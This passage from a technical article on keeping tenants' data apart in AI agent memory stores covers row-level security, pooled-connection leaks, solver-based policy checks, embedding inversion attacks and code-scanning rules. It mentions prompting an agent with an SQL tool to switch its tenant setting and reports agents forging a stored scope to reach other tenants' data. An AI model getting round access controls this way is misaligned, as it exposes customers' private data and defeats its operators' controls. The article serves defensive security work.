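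    embedding vector(2)
);
ALTER TABLE memories ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE memories FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY tenant_only ON memories
    USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant', true))
    WITH CHECK (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant', true));
```

The policy has the same form as one in *SET LOCAL &lt;var&gt; doesn't become undefined after transaction is commited*, a thread on PostgreSQL's mailing list. `USING` decides which existing rows a request may see or change, and `WITH CHECK` decides which rows it may write. Both compare the row's tenant with `app.tenant`, a setting that the application fills in for each request:

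```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.tenant = 'alder';
SELECT body FROM memories
    ORDER BY embedding <=> '[1,0]' LIMIT 1;
COMMIT;
```

The operator `<=>` computes cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. Birch's memory is at distance 0.2 from the question and Alder's is at 0.4, so without the policy the search returns Birch's. With the policy, PostgreSQL discards Birch's row and returns Alder's, even though the query has no tenant condition. A search that uses an approximate index may still miss some of Alder's rows, as it may with a filter in the query, but other tenants' rows stay hidden.

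This protects a search that lacks its filter, as in Version 1 of the memory service, and the unguarded fetch by identifier in Version 4. It does not protect Version 2, because if the application copies `app.tenant` from the request body, PostgreSQL will apply its rules for whichever tenant the attacker names.

Several mistakes switch the protection off without causing an error. The middle column is based on PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, except in the last row, which concerns the value the policy reads.

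| Mistake | What PostgreSQL does | Where an inspector finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A policy exists, but nobody enabled row security on the table | Ignores the policy | Migrations, read through to the last one |
| The application connects as the table's owner, without `FORCE` | Skips the policy | Migrations for the table, deployment files for the login |
| The application's role is a superuser or has `BYPASSRLS` | Skips the policy, even with `FORCE` | Role definitions, if any file contains them |
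| A second ordinary policy admits more rows | Accepts a row if either policy does | Migrations |
| A reused connection keeps another request's tenant | Applies the policy with the wrong tenant | Application code and connection settings |

The ownership mistake is easy to make because many web frameworks use the same database login to run migrations and serve requests, so that login creates and owns the tables. The policy looks sound in the migrations, and an inspector has to read the deployment files to see that the application is exempt from it. In the official PostgreSQL Docker image, the user named in `POSTGRES_USER` is a superuser, so an application that logs in as that user bypasses every policy.

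Extra policies deserve a close look because PostgreSQL joins ordinary policies with OR. If a developer adds a policy with `USING (true)` so that support staff can see all memories, but forgets to limit it to the support role, every tenant can read every row. Declaring the tenant policy as `RESTRICTIVE` avoids this, because PostgreSQL joins restrictive policies with AND. The table also needs at least one ordinary policy, or queries return no rows.

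### The tenant left on a connection

Opening a database connection takes time, so applications keep connections open and reuse them. PgBouncer, a program that shares PostgreSQL connections among clients, has a transaction pooling mode in which each transaction may use a different connection.

Suppose a Birch user sends a question. The application runs `SET app.tenant = 'birch'` and then runs the search as a separate transaction. PgBouncer sends the `SET` over connection 3 and the search over connection 7, where an earlier request left the value `alder`. PostgreSQL applies the policy for Alder, and the Birch user receives Alder's memories. A test with only one connection would pass because the `SET` and the search would share it.

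PgBouncer's table of supported features listed `SET` as "Never" working in this mode. A newer copy, published by the PostgreSQL distribution Pigsty, shows that `SET` works since PgBouncer 1.26.0 for parameters that PostgreSQL reports to clients. Those don't include parameters that the application defines, such as `app.tenant`. The change does help applications that give each tenant a separate schema (a named group of tables) and select it with `search_path`. According to PgBouncer's changelog, one client's choice of schema could previously affect other clients, and the new version tracks `search_path` by default on PostgreSQL 18 and later.

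`SET LOCAL` prevents the mix-up because the value expires when the transaction ends. The search must run in the same transaction, and `SET LOCAL` has no effect outside one. In hand-written code the inspector must check this on every path, but a library can make it a configuration check. django-rls-tenants' *Connection Pooling* explains that this add-on for the Django web framework keeps the tenant for the whole session by default, and that the `USE_LOCAL_SET` setting switches it to `SET LOCAL`. An inspector who finds a pooler in transaction mode and no `USE_LOCAL_SET` has found a likely leak without reading any application logic.

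Kostya, who started the mailing-list thread, found that after the value expires, the setting reads as an empty string, whereas on a fresh connection it is undefined. With the policy above, a request that doesn't set its tenant gets no rows on a fresh connection, but on a reused one it gets any row whose `tenant_id` is an empty string. The table should therefore also forbid empty identifiers.

This policy's protection depends on who can change `app.tenant`. PostgreSQL lets any connected role set it, and some agents have a tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes. Girnus and colleagues found such a tool, `execute_sql`, on 70 publicly reachable hosts. Under this policy, a model with that tool could be prompted to run `SET app.tenant = 'alder'` before its query. Giving each tenant a separate database role and comparing `tenant_id` with `current_user` is stronger, provided the connection logs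 in as that role and cannot switch to another. This approach also requires creating and managing a role for every customer.

### Searching for a request that should fail

An inspector who reads policies one at a time can miss how they combine. An alternative is to translate the policies into a logical formula and use a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to check whether they allow any forbidden request.

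*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates Amazon Web Services (AWS) access policies into logical formulas about requests. It checks the formulas with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which can handle text and numbers as well as true and false. To compare two policies *P* and *Q*, Zelkova searches for a request that *P* allows and *Q* doesn't (*P* ∧ ¬*Q*). If *Q* describes the most access a company is willing to give, any such request reveals a flaw in *P*. If the solver proves that no such request exists, *P* stays within the limit for every possible request. Amazon was already running Zelkova many millions of times a day in 2018.

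A simplified policy for stored memory files shows how this works. Each tenant has a folder:

```text
ALLOW read memories/*        for any logged-in caller
DENY  read memories/alder/*  if caller.tenant != "alder"
```

As on AWS, a denial overrides a permission. Let *u* be the caller's tenant and *p* the path of the requested file. The policy becomes:

allowed(*u*, *p*) = [*p* starts with "memories/"] ∧ ¬([*p* starts with "memories/alder/"] ∧ *u* ≠ "alder")

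To test Alder's protection, the inspector asks for a request with allowed(*u*, *p*) true, *p* in Alder's folder and *u* ≠ "alder". The policy denies every request that meets the last two conditions, so the formula contradicts itself and the solver reports that no such request exists. For Birch's folder, the solver finds a request with *u* = "alder" and *p* = "memories/birch/1", because the developer forgot to add a similar denial there. A pattern rule that looks for a denial with a tenant condition would have passed this policy. A rule that forbids any `ALLOW` with a wildcard would have flagged it, but would have done so even if every folder had its own denial.

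The obvious repair is a single line that allows each caller to read `memories/{caller.tenant}/*`. The inspector can then use the solver to check all tenants at once, looking for a tenant *t* other than *u* whose folder contains a file that *u* may read. The solver finds such a case when one tenant is called `alder` and another is called `alder/eu`, because the file `memories/alder/eu/1` is in both folders. Most human reviewers would miss this. If the inspector adds the assumption that tenant names contain no slash, no such case remains, but the sign-up code then has to enforce that assumption.

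Row-level security policies have a similar structure, so the method applies to them in principle. A table with one policy for the tenant's own rows and another for shared rows gives the formula [tenant_id = app.tenant] ∨ [shared = true]. The solver will produce a row from another tenant that is marked as shared, and a person then has to decide whether access to it is intended. Zelkova itself reads AWS policies and wouldn't analyse such a table.

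A proof covers only the identity passed to the policy. If an agent logs in to storage under one role for all its users, the formula contains the agent's role but no user's tenant. The solver can prove that only the agent reads the files, but it can't determine whether Birch's questions return Alder's memories.

### Reading embeddings amounts to reading text

Companies sometimes give wider access to embeddings than to text, because a list of numbers looks anonymous. In PostgreSQL a migration might contain this line:

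```sql
GRANT SELECT (id, embedding) ON memories TO analytics;
```

The `analytics` role can't read the `body` column, but this protects the memories only if an attacker can't recover much of the text by inverting the embeddings.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reported the first strong results in recovering text from embeddings, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Their method, Vec2Text, first uses a model to guess the text from its embedding. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the target. A second model then uses the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them to write a better guess. The attacker repeats this until the two embeddings nearly match. The attacker must be able to send texts to the embedding model but doesn't need access to its internals.

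With 50 rounds and a search over several candidates in each, Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts from the same kind of source as its training data (a token is a word or part of one). For texts averaging 81 tokens, embedded with an OpenAI model, it recovered only 8% exactly but got many individual words right. On 32-token extracts from clinical notes with invented names, it recovered 26% exactly, along with 89% of the full names. From a memory such as "Alder's contract renews in March", an attacker mostly wants the name and the month.

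*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the main experiment and got 94%. In another setting, it got only 4.8%, compared with 60.9% in the original, so the attack's success depends heavily on the conditions.

Attackers can still recover text from the embeddings of newer models. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text against two commercial models and an older open one, and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short memory. With only five rounds of correction, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, disregarding differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces. They also recovered 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics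 cards.

The health figure may be partly due to predictable phrasing, since many of the prompts begin with phrases like "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how much a model could guess from such patterns without the embedding. They also didn't measure how often names or numbers are recovered. But they used a small search budget, so a determined attacker could do better. They conclude that stored embeddings need access controls suited to the text they encode.

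Other researchers have reduced what an attacker needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which doesn't require training on the victim's data but must be able to query the victim's embedding model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) shows that a system called vec2vec can translate embeddings from one model's space to another's without matching pairs of examples. For one pair of models, the translated embedding was closest to its true counterpart 99% of the time. Keeping the embedding model's name secret is therefore weak protection.

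Adding random noise to embeddings used to look like an effective defence that did little harm to search. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount reduced search quality by 2% and cut the attack's word-overlap score to 13% of its original value. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain part of that drop in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. If the attacker can obtain only noisy embeddings, both the target embedding and the embedding of the attacker's guess contain noise, and the errors combine. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each number shifts a 768-number embedding by about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. The difference between two noisy embeddings is off by about √2 times as much, or 0.39, which swamps the small corrections the attack makes in its later rounds.

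Wang and colleagues trained a network on only noisy embeddings to remove the noise before inversion. Their word-overlap score was about 154% higher than Vec2Text's on the same noisy data. The noise had badly weakened Vec2Text, so it may still make inversion harder despite this improvement, but adding noise doesn't justify giving embeddings to a role that isn't allowed to read the text. An inspector should treat the `GRANT` above as if it included `body`, and treat backups and exports that contain only embeddings as if they included the text.

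### When the deployed system differs from the files

Every check so far examines intended settings, which may differ from those on the running system. An engineer who opens a firewall port by hand during an outage may forget to close it, and the infrastructure definition will still show it closed. A migration can fail on one server and succeed on the others. If the deployment file takes the API key from an environment variable, the inspector can't tell from the file whether the variable will have a value when the server starts.

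Software versions cause less obvious differences. The Compose file for Qdrant doesn't name a version, so the settings that apply depend on when somebody last downloaded the program. Servers in a Qdrant cluster communicate through an internal port, and Qdrant only began checking the key on that port by default in version 1.20.0. The same file can therefore leave the port protected on one cluster and unprotected on another. Old versions can stay in use for a long time. In Girnus and colleagues' data from late 2025, the most common Chroma version was 0.6.3, released in January of that year.

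A product can also have a security flaw even when every setting in its configuration file is correct. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), the vector store Milvus opened a second port, 9091, by default, and attackers could use it to bypass authentication. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed the flaw. An inspector could have confirmed that authentication was on and the main port was private and still missed the flaw, unless they knew about the second port or checked the version against a list of known flaws.

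Some differences are quick to find with access to the live system. In PostgreSQL, the `relrowsecurity` and `relforcerowsecurity` columns of the `pg_class` catalogue table show whether row security is enabled and forced on each table. A single query on the production database shows whether the migrations took effect there, but not which tenant the application will put in `app.tenant`.

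## Rules that search code for a missing filter or check

The application's code determines which tenant, if any, a request specifies. The easiest way to inspect that code is with a pattern rule, which describes a structure in the syntax tree so that a tool can report every place where it occurs. Semgrep, a widely used tool of this kind, lets developers write the structure as ordinary code with placeholders.

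### A rule for searches with no tenant

In Semgrep's notation, three dots stand for any number of items, and a name that begins with a dollar sign stands for a single expression. The pattern `requests.get(..., verify=False, ...)` finds that argument anywhere in the call, according to Semgrep's *Rule pattern syntax*. A rule can also have exceptions, described in Semgrep's *Rule syntax*, which drop a match if it fits a second shape or lies inside one. A rule for a missing tenant filter is therefore a broad pattern with exceptions. In pseudocode:

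```text
rule: search-without-tenant
report   $STORE.search(...)
unless   $STORE.search(..., filter={..., "tenant": $VALUE, ...}, ...)
unless   $STORE.search(..., namespace=$VALUE, ...)
```

Without the namespace exception, the rule would report every search that separates tenants by namespace, as Pinecone recommends.

The tool reports Version 1 of the memory service because its search matches the broad pattern and neither exception. It does not report Version 3. It also does not report either form of Version 2, because the rule requires a tenant value but places no condition on that value.

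A stricter rule could accept only the text `user.tenant_id`. It would catch both forms of Version 2, but it would also flag code that first sets `tenant = user.tenant_id` and then filters on `tenant`. The rule would need data-flow analysis to accept that code too.

Version 4 passes too, because its flaw is in a call to `fetch`. A second rule can cover it:

```text
rule: fetch-without-ownership-check
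report   $STORE.fetch(...)
unless   the same function compares $MEMORY.tenant with $CALLER.tenant_id
```

| Code | Leaks on this path? | Search rule | Fetch rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1, no filter | Yes | Reports it | No fetch to check |
| Version 2, tenant from the request or the model | Yes | Passes it | No fetch to check |
| Version 3, tenant from the login | No | Passes it | No fetch to check |
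| Version 4, unguarded fetch | Yes | Passes it | Reports it |
| Version 4 with the ownership check | No | Passes it | Passes it |

Code can easily pass the fetch rule by accident. If a developer compares the two tenants, logs a warning when they differ and returns the memory anyway, the function still passes because it contains the comparison.

Filters that the code adds only under some conditions need a separate rule. A function might start with an empty filter and add the tenant only if the request has one, so a request without a tenant searches everything. Sarj's *no-optional-tenant-predicate* reports this mistake in Python code that builds SQL queries. It checks each function for the tenant column names the team has configured, so it would need new patterns to check a vector store's filter arguments.

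### When the filter is somewhere else

Suppose a careful developer wraps the store in a class that always adds the tenant:

```python
class TenantStore:
    def __init__(self, inner, tenant_id):
        self.inner = inner
        self.tenant_id = tenant_id

    def search(self, query, **options):
        options["filter"] = {"tenant": self.tenant_id}
        return self.inner.search(query, **options)

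# in another file
memories = TenantStore(store, user.tenant_id)
hits = memories.search(query, top_k=5)
```

This is safer than Version 3 because whoever writes the last line can't forget the filter. The search rule still reports this code twice. The last line has no filter argument, and the call to `self.inner.search` has one only inside `options`, which the pattern doesn't cover. If the program has 40 such searches, the team gets 41 false alarms. Exempting any variable called `memories` would silence 40 of them, but it would also hide an unfiltered search if someone later gave the raw store that name.

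The broad pattern `$STORE.search(...)` also matches `re.search`, Python's function for finding text in a string. Limiting the rule to files that import a vector store's library removes these false matches, but also makes it skip files that receive the store as an argument without importing the library.

The same difficulty arises when the check is in a helper function:

```python
def get_memory(request):
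    user = authenticate(request.token)
    memory = store.fetch(request.memory_id)
    require_owner(memory, user)
    return memory
```

If `require_owner` compares the tenants and raises an error when they differ, this code is safe. The fetch rule still reports it because the comparison is in another function. Adding `require_owner` to the exceptions removes the false alarm, but the rule then checks only the function's name, so it will still accept the code if someone later empties the function.

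### Querying the whole program

CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, instead turns the codebase into a database that holds the syntax tree, the control flow and the data flow, according to GitHub's *About CodeQL*. For a Java program, one table has a row for every expression and another for every statement. A rule is a query over these tables. For the example above, a query could find every `fetch` whose result reaches a `return` without passing through any function that compares its tenant with the caller's. It would follow the call into `require_owner`, even in another file, and find the comparison. If someone emptied `require_owner`, the query would start reporting `get_memory`.

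Following values through a whole program takes a lot of computation, and the result is incomplete. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes local data flow, which stays within one function and is usually fast and precise, from global data flow, which also follows values between functions and through the properties of objects. Global analysis can't follow values through libraries whose source code is unavailable, and it has to determine which functions a call may reach when the program chooses the function only at run time. Agent programs make such calls constantly. The model outputs a tool's name, the program looks it up in a table, and a line such as `tools[name](**arguments)` may call any function in that table.

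How much code a tool analyses together also depends on its edition and the type of scan. According to Semgrep's *Perform cross-file analysis*, the free edition analyses one function at a time. The paid product follows calls between functions in the same file by default, and between files if a team enables it. Cross-file analysis doesn't run on pull requests, and a full scan falls back to analysing files separately if preparing the analysis takes more than 5 GB of memory or the scan lasts more than three hours. The same rule can therefore produce different results for the same helper function on a pull request and in a full scan.

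CodeQL's standard C# queries include one for insecure direct object references, and GitHub rates that query's precision as medium. GitHub's *Predicate hasInsecureDirectObjectReference* defines the target as a method that modifies a resource chosen by a user-supplied identifier without any check based on the current user. A C# copy of Version 4's fetch would not meet that definition because it only reads.

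In *False positive* (alensiljak, 2024), a developer reported dozens of probable false alarms from this query and a companion query for missing authorization. The project checked permissions with a custom attribute, a label above each function naming the permission it requires. The maintainers replied that they could hardly see how general rules would recognise such a system, and that unless someone had a better idea, the developer would have to dismiss the reports. But some of the reports may have been correct. As the developer describes it, the attribute establishes that a user may use a function such as adding events, but not that the user may access the particular event whose number is in the request. A query that accepted the attribute as a sufficient check would miss the flaw in Version 4.

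### ClawAudit

Ready-made rules are poor at finding access control flaws. In *ABSENTIA* (2026), CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30 tested in web applications. Rules written for agents can do better on other kinds of flaw. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reports that its 57 rules found 40 of 42 flaws, while Semgrep found 10. The benchmark covers code execution, leaked credentials and tool configuration, but not tenant isolation.

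*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of custom rules on an agent's own code. The researchers studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's machine and can use its files, command line, browser and stored passwords. The project published 602 security advisories between the end of January and the middle of May 2026. For 446 of them, the researchers could recover the vulnerable code by taking the JavaScript or TypeScript files that the fix changed, as they were just before the fix.

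ClawAudit is a set of 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries written from the 229 advisories published before April 2026. Most describe a risky operation with no protective call nearby. For example, one CodeQL query reports code that builds a file path from a variable with a name like `filename` or `userpath`, unless the same function contains a call to `startsWith`, `realpath` or another function on a list of known checks. The researchers added the finished rules to each tool's standard rules and tested them once on the 217 later advisories.

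| Tool | Standard rules | With ClawAudit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

Recall on the earlier advisories was similar, at 65.5% and 79.0%, so the rules didn't only detect the cases they were derived from. All the advisories concern one project, though, and code from another team may use other names for its checks.

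The access control results combine all 446 advisories, including the roughly half that the researchers had used to write the rules. In authorization bypass, the program has a check, but it produces the wrong result. The paper labels both CWE-285 and CWE-862 "missing authorization".

| Type of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep, standard → with ClawAudit | CodeQL, standard → with ClawAudit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
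| Authorization bypass (CWE-863) | 77 | 23.4% → 58.4% | 9.1% → 80.5% |
| Missing authorization (CWE-285) | 18 | 16.7% → 66.7% | 0% → 83.3% |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 10 | 10% → 50% | 0% → 40% |
| User-controlled key (CWE-639) | 10 | 40% → 50% | 0% → 60% |

Among the later advisories alone, Semgrep with ClawAudit found 70% of 37 authorization bypasses and CodeQL found 81%. For CWE-285, they found 71% and 86%, but there were only seven advisories. For CWE-639, the flaw in Version 2, the 47 Semgrep rules found one advisory that the standard rules had missed.

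Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute CodeQL's lead to its handling of helper functions, because its queries can recognise a protective call anywhere in the function, while their Semgrep rules check only the immediately surrounding code. The sample query accepts any call with a listed name, regardless of what the call checks, and doesn't analyse the helper's code, so it does less than the whole-program analysis described above.

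### What counted as a detection

The scoring was generous because a tool got credit for an advisory if it reported anything in a file that the repair changed. If one file contained both Version 4's unguarded fetch and an export function that builds a file path carelessly, a report about the path would count as finding the ownership flaw. The researchers chose this method because repairs often move code around, so a correct report can be several lines away from the edit. They acknowledge that the method can credit unrelated findings and can miss a correct report in a file that the repair didn't change.

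Part of the rise from 13.8% to 75.1% probably comes from chance hits, because CodeQL with ClawAudit reports more findings in more places. On a complete copy of OpenClaw from June 2026, with 16,433 source files, it produced 3,756 findings, or about 0.23 per file. If findings fell on files at random, a repair that changed one file would have a 20% chance of a hit, and one that changed five files would have a 68% chance. The standard queries produced only 216 findings on the same code, which gives chances of about 1% and 6%. These chances are only a rough guide, because real findings cluster in some files.

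Semgrep with ClawAudit produced 3,473 findings on the same copy. The researchers inspected 25 findings from each tool and judged 3 from each to be real, or 6 of 50 (12%). With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. A finding counted as real if one reviewer thought the code matched the pattern the rule describes, even if no one had shown an attack. The researchers also spread the sample across the rules that had fired, so rules with few findings may be overrepresented. At ten minutes each, reviewing the Semgrep findings alone would take one person more than 14 working weeks.

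Each of the six real findings came from a different, narrowly written rule. One of these rules flags authorization functions that allow requests by default, as Aegra's did when nobody had installed a handler. The rules that produced the most findings had no real findings in the sample. They infer from a variable's name whether an attacker controls it, but in production code a variable called `userpath` may hold a path that the program computed itself. A team could run the narrow rules on every change and the broad ones only in occasional audits.

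On the complete copy, 21 of the 104 standard CodeQL queries didn't finish within four hours each on a machine with 64 processor cores. These included the queries for command injection and request forgery, which follow data through the whole program. ClawAudit's own queries finished in seconds or minutes, many of them because they look for a check only in the surrounding function. According to the paper, this result applies to one codebase and one time limit. Still, it suggests that tracing data through the whole program, the method best suited to following a check into a helper function, may be impractical on a large agent, at least without queries that start from a few chosen functions.

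### Why a missing check has no visible form

Consider two functions from an agent that keeps both memories and public help pages in one store:

```python
def get_memory(request):
    user = authenticate(request.token)
    return store.fetch(request.id)

def get_help_page(request):
    user = authenticate(request.token)
    return store.fetch(request.id)
```

`get_memory` leaks and `get_help_page` doesn't, but apart from their names they have the same syntax tree and data flow. Any rule that ignores names must report both or neither, so it will be wrong about one of them. A more sophisticated analysis of the same code wouldn't help, because the functions differ in who may read their records, and neither function specifies this.

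Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute ClawAudit's misses to cases where safety depends on what the developers intended. For example, code that reads a list of forbidden commands looks the same whether or not the list is complete, and ClawAudit found only 37.5% of the advisories about incomplete lists with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. The paper also counts authorization and resource ownership among the cases that depend on intent. ClawAudit's rules work well when the unsafe code has a recurring shape, such as following a symbolic link without checking where it leads, where both tools found 13 of 15 advisories.

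That is hard to reconcile with its own figure of about 80% for authorization bypass with CodeQL. In some of those cases, the vulnerable code failed to call a named helper function, so the query could search for the missing call. The generous scoring may explain others. The lower result for CWE-639 fits the explanation better, although ten advisories are too few to be sure.

Semgrep, which sells a tool for finding flaws in code, explains in its documentation that nothing in the code shows an ownership check is missing. In its example, a shop must keep `/order/1337` private, while `/article/1234` is public. The company therefore advises teams to write custom rules that describe the access logic they expect. Among older research tools, CanCheck also needed developers to supply the authorization rules, and SPACE needed them to match the application's resources to a catalogue of known types, according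 to *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025).

A tool can also infer the policy from the rest of the program. If 19 searches filter by tenant and one doesn't, that one is worth checking. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) notes that detectors of missing checks in systems code work this way, but that a tool checking authorization must also establish whose value the code is comparing. A language model can also propose a policy from names such as `get_help_page`. With either method, the policy is a guess about what the developers intended.

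### One approved way to reach memory

A team that controls its own code doesn't have to guess. It can write the policy once, in a single file, and forbid every other file to touch the store:

```python
# memory_access.py
def search_memories(session, text):
    return store.search(embed(text), top_k=5,
                        filter={"tenant": session.tenant_id})

def get_memory(session, memory_id):
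    memory = store.fetch(memory_id)
    if memory is None or memory.tenant != session.tenant_id:
        raise NotFound()
    return memory
```

```text
rule: direct-store-access
report   any import of the vector store's library
report   any use of memory_access.store
except   in memory_access.py
```

Semgrep supports this directly, because a rule can exclude particular files and Semgrep recognises imported names under an alias. The inspector can use the syntax tree to check whether any file other than `memory_access.py` touches the store, and no longer has to decide whether a search needs a filter, which can't be determined from the code. The wrapper's false alarms also disappear, since calls to `search_memories` are always allowed.

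All four versions of the memory service, including Version 3, break the new rule because each calls the store directly. The rule's main drawback is that the team has to rewrite them to use the approved functions. Web frameworks offer a milder form of the same idea. GitHub's *Insecure direct object reference* notes that developers who use the Ruby library ActiveRecord usually reach a record through its association with the current user or organisation, which makes them less likely to access someone else's record by accident.

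Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, describe an approved path of this kind in a production system that used a relational database, not a vector store. The database connection rejects plain SQL text and accepts only query objects made by a builder, which requires the user's permitted tenants and always adds the tenant condition. They used static analysis to confirm that every tool reached the database through this path. They argue that without it, the number of places where someone can forget the condition grows with the number of tools times the number of tables. An agent with 20 tools and 5 tables could have up to 100 such places.

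If the `direct-store-access` rule reports nothing, no scanned file other than `memory_access.py` imports the library or uses the store object by name. This doesn't prove that tenants are isolated, because code can reach Qdrant in other ways. A program can send an ordinary web request without using the library, or load a library whose name it computes at run time. A memory toolkit such as Mem0 may open its own connection from code that the team doesn't scan, and a reporting job in another repository may hold the same key. The team can ban some of these routes by name, but it has to think of each one.

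The rule also doesn't examine the approved file, which can itself contain flaws. Baig and colleagues found one in their own code during development. Their program read tenant numbers with a Python pattern, `\d`, that matches digits in every script, and then converted them to ordinary integers. Two groups whose names looked different to an administrator, one with Arabic-Indic digits and one with Western digits, could therefore give access to the same tenant. In Open WebUI release 0.8.11, the central access check had no branch for knowledge bases. People still have to read the approved file closely, but it may have only a hundred of the agent's hundred thousand lines.

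The function's arguments matter as much as its body. If `search_memories` took a tenant identifier instead of a session, a developer could pass `request.tenant_id` and bring back Version 2 without breaking the rule. Taking a session is better if only the login code can create one, which a second rule can enforce by banning session creation anywhere else. In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, removing the tenant argument from the tools prevented the model from naming another tenant, but in 12 of 56 trials agents got around this by forging the stored scope, which they could write to.

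A single policy also suits some permissions better than others. "Each tenant reads its own memories" fits in one line. Memories that belong to a team within Alder, or that Alder has shared with Birch, need more conditions in the approved file, and someone has to write those conditions correctly. Maintenance jobs that legitimately cover every tenant need an exception. The rule reports nothing wherever an exception applies, so an inspector should read the list of excluded files before trusting an empty report.

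The damage from one missed direct call depends on the database. In Baig and colleagues' comparison, a query that bypasses their approved path returns every tenant's rows, while one that bypasses enforcement by the database returns an error. A shared Qdrant collection behaves the first way, and a Weaviate collection with multi-tenancy on behaves the second. A team that has to use a shared collection can put `memory_access.py` in its own service and give the database key only to that service, so that stray calls from anywhere else fail.

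## Using a language model to infer who may read what

When a team puts all access to memory in one file, that file also shows who may read what. Most programs have no such file, so an inspector has to work out the ownership rules from the code. Language models can now do part of that work.

### When the same code is right and when it is wrong

The rules that separate `get_memory` from `get_help_page` also differ between applications. *ABSENTIA* gives the example of a function that returns an invoice by number to any logged-in user. The function is flawed if each invoice belongs to one account, but correct if users share invoices. Likewise, `get_memory` in Version 4 of the memory service would need no repair if one company ran the service as a shared notebook for all its staff.

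Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, describe such flaws as a gap between two policies. Let *P*(*q*) be the decision that the designers intend for a request *q*, and *C*(*q*) the decision that the code makes. The flaws are the requests in this set:

{*q* : *P*(*q*) = deny and *C*(*q*) = allow}

An inspector can read *C* from the code, but developers rarely document *P*. Repairing the flaw also requires knowing *P*, because a check that is too strict refuses requests that *P* allows. For example, if Alder has deliberately shared a memory with Birch, the simple ownership check that repairs Version 4 will block Birch's access to it.

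Some older tools inferred *P* from a single kind of clue. RoleCast and MACE compared the checks on similar operations. MOCGuard infers ownership from the database schema, where a column such as `tenant_id` suggests that each row belongs to a tenant. A language model can use both clues, along with names and comments. In Aegra, for example, the functions for reading threads filtered by owner. An inspector could infer from this that threads are private and that the missing filter on new runs was probably a mistake.

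Inferring access rules gets harder as the rules get more complicated. *Reparo* (2026) tested access policies that models had written for 228 code repositories. After a repair step, nearly all the policies were valid, but they matched the real authorization decisions less often when those decisions combined more conditions. A model is therefore more likely to correctly infer the rule "each tenant reads its own memories" than one that also covers teams, shared folders and support staff.

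### Mapping the routes

ABSENTIA is a procedure that directs language-model agents through an application's source code. It first lists the application's routes and then audits them one at a time, without running the program. A route is an HTTP method and a web address pattern that the application answers, such as `GET /memories/<memory_id>`.

To start the mapping, an agent reads the directory layout, the list of dependencies and the imports. It reports the web framework, the database and the login library, and how the application decides who may see which records, whether by ownership, ranked roles or both. For Indico, a conference-management program, the agent's report lists the Flask framework, the PostgreSQL and SQLite databases, and the Flask-Multipass login library.

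Two more agents then independently write search expressions for the application. In Indico, `_bp.add_url_rule` declares a route, `request.view_args` holds values from the request, and `session.user` identifies the caller. ABSENTIA searches the source code for both agents' expressions, because a route that neither set matches would not be audited. These expressions resemble Semgrep's pattern rules, except that a model writes a new set for every application.

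For the fetch in Version 4, the result might look like this:

```text
ROUTE        GET /memories/<memory_id>
FUNCTION     get_memory(request)
AUTH CHECK   user = authenticate(request.token)
USER INPUT   request.memory_id
DB QUERY     store.fetch(request.memory_id)
```

A real record also gives the file and line of each element. It contains no verdict, only a list of places to read.

### Looking for a request that breaks the rule

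Another agent receives this record and reads the function that handles the route, following its calls into other files as far as it needs to. It then lists the route's invariants, which are the properties that must always hold, and looks for the code that enforces each one. For each invariant, it tries to describe a request that the code would accept but the invariant forbids. The researchers call this invariant falsification.

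In `get_memory`, the agent can see that each memory has a `tenant` field and that the neighbouring `recall` function filters on it. It can infer that memories are private to a tenant and look for code that compares the memory's tenant with the caller's. It finds only the login check, which every Birch user passes. Its report would contain roughly this:

```text
PROPERTY      A memory goes only to callers from the tenant that owns it
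CODE          get_memory authenticates, then fetches by identifier alone
REQUEST       GET /memories/7 from a Birch user, where 7 is Alder's memory
PRECONDITION  The Birch user knows the identifier
EFFECT        The response contains Alder's memory
```

If the developer adds the ownership check, the server refuses that request and the agent should report nothing. The search in `recall` should also pass, because its filter enforces the property. The format also helps the developer, who can try the described request on a test system instead of having to work out what a bare warning about missing authorization means.

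The agent can still infer the wrong policy. It falsely flags `get_help_page` if it treats help pages as private, and it misses the leak in `get_memory` if it treats everything in the store as public.

Some flaws need two routes. For example, one route might let a Birch user label a new memory as Alder's, and Version 3's search would then return it to Alder. ABSENTIA asks each agent to note behaviour that is harmless alone but could matter in combination. It then pairs notes and findings about the same file and gives each pair to another agent. In 30 runs it reported 42 such combinations, and a model confirmed about half of the 13 it checked. No flaw in the benchmark needs two routes, so ABSENTIA's recall for such flaws is unknown.

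### Thirty flaws in BAC-Bench

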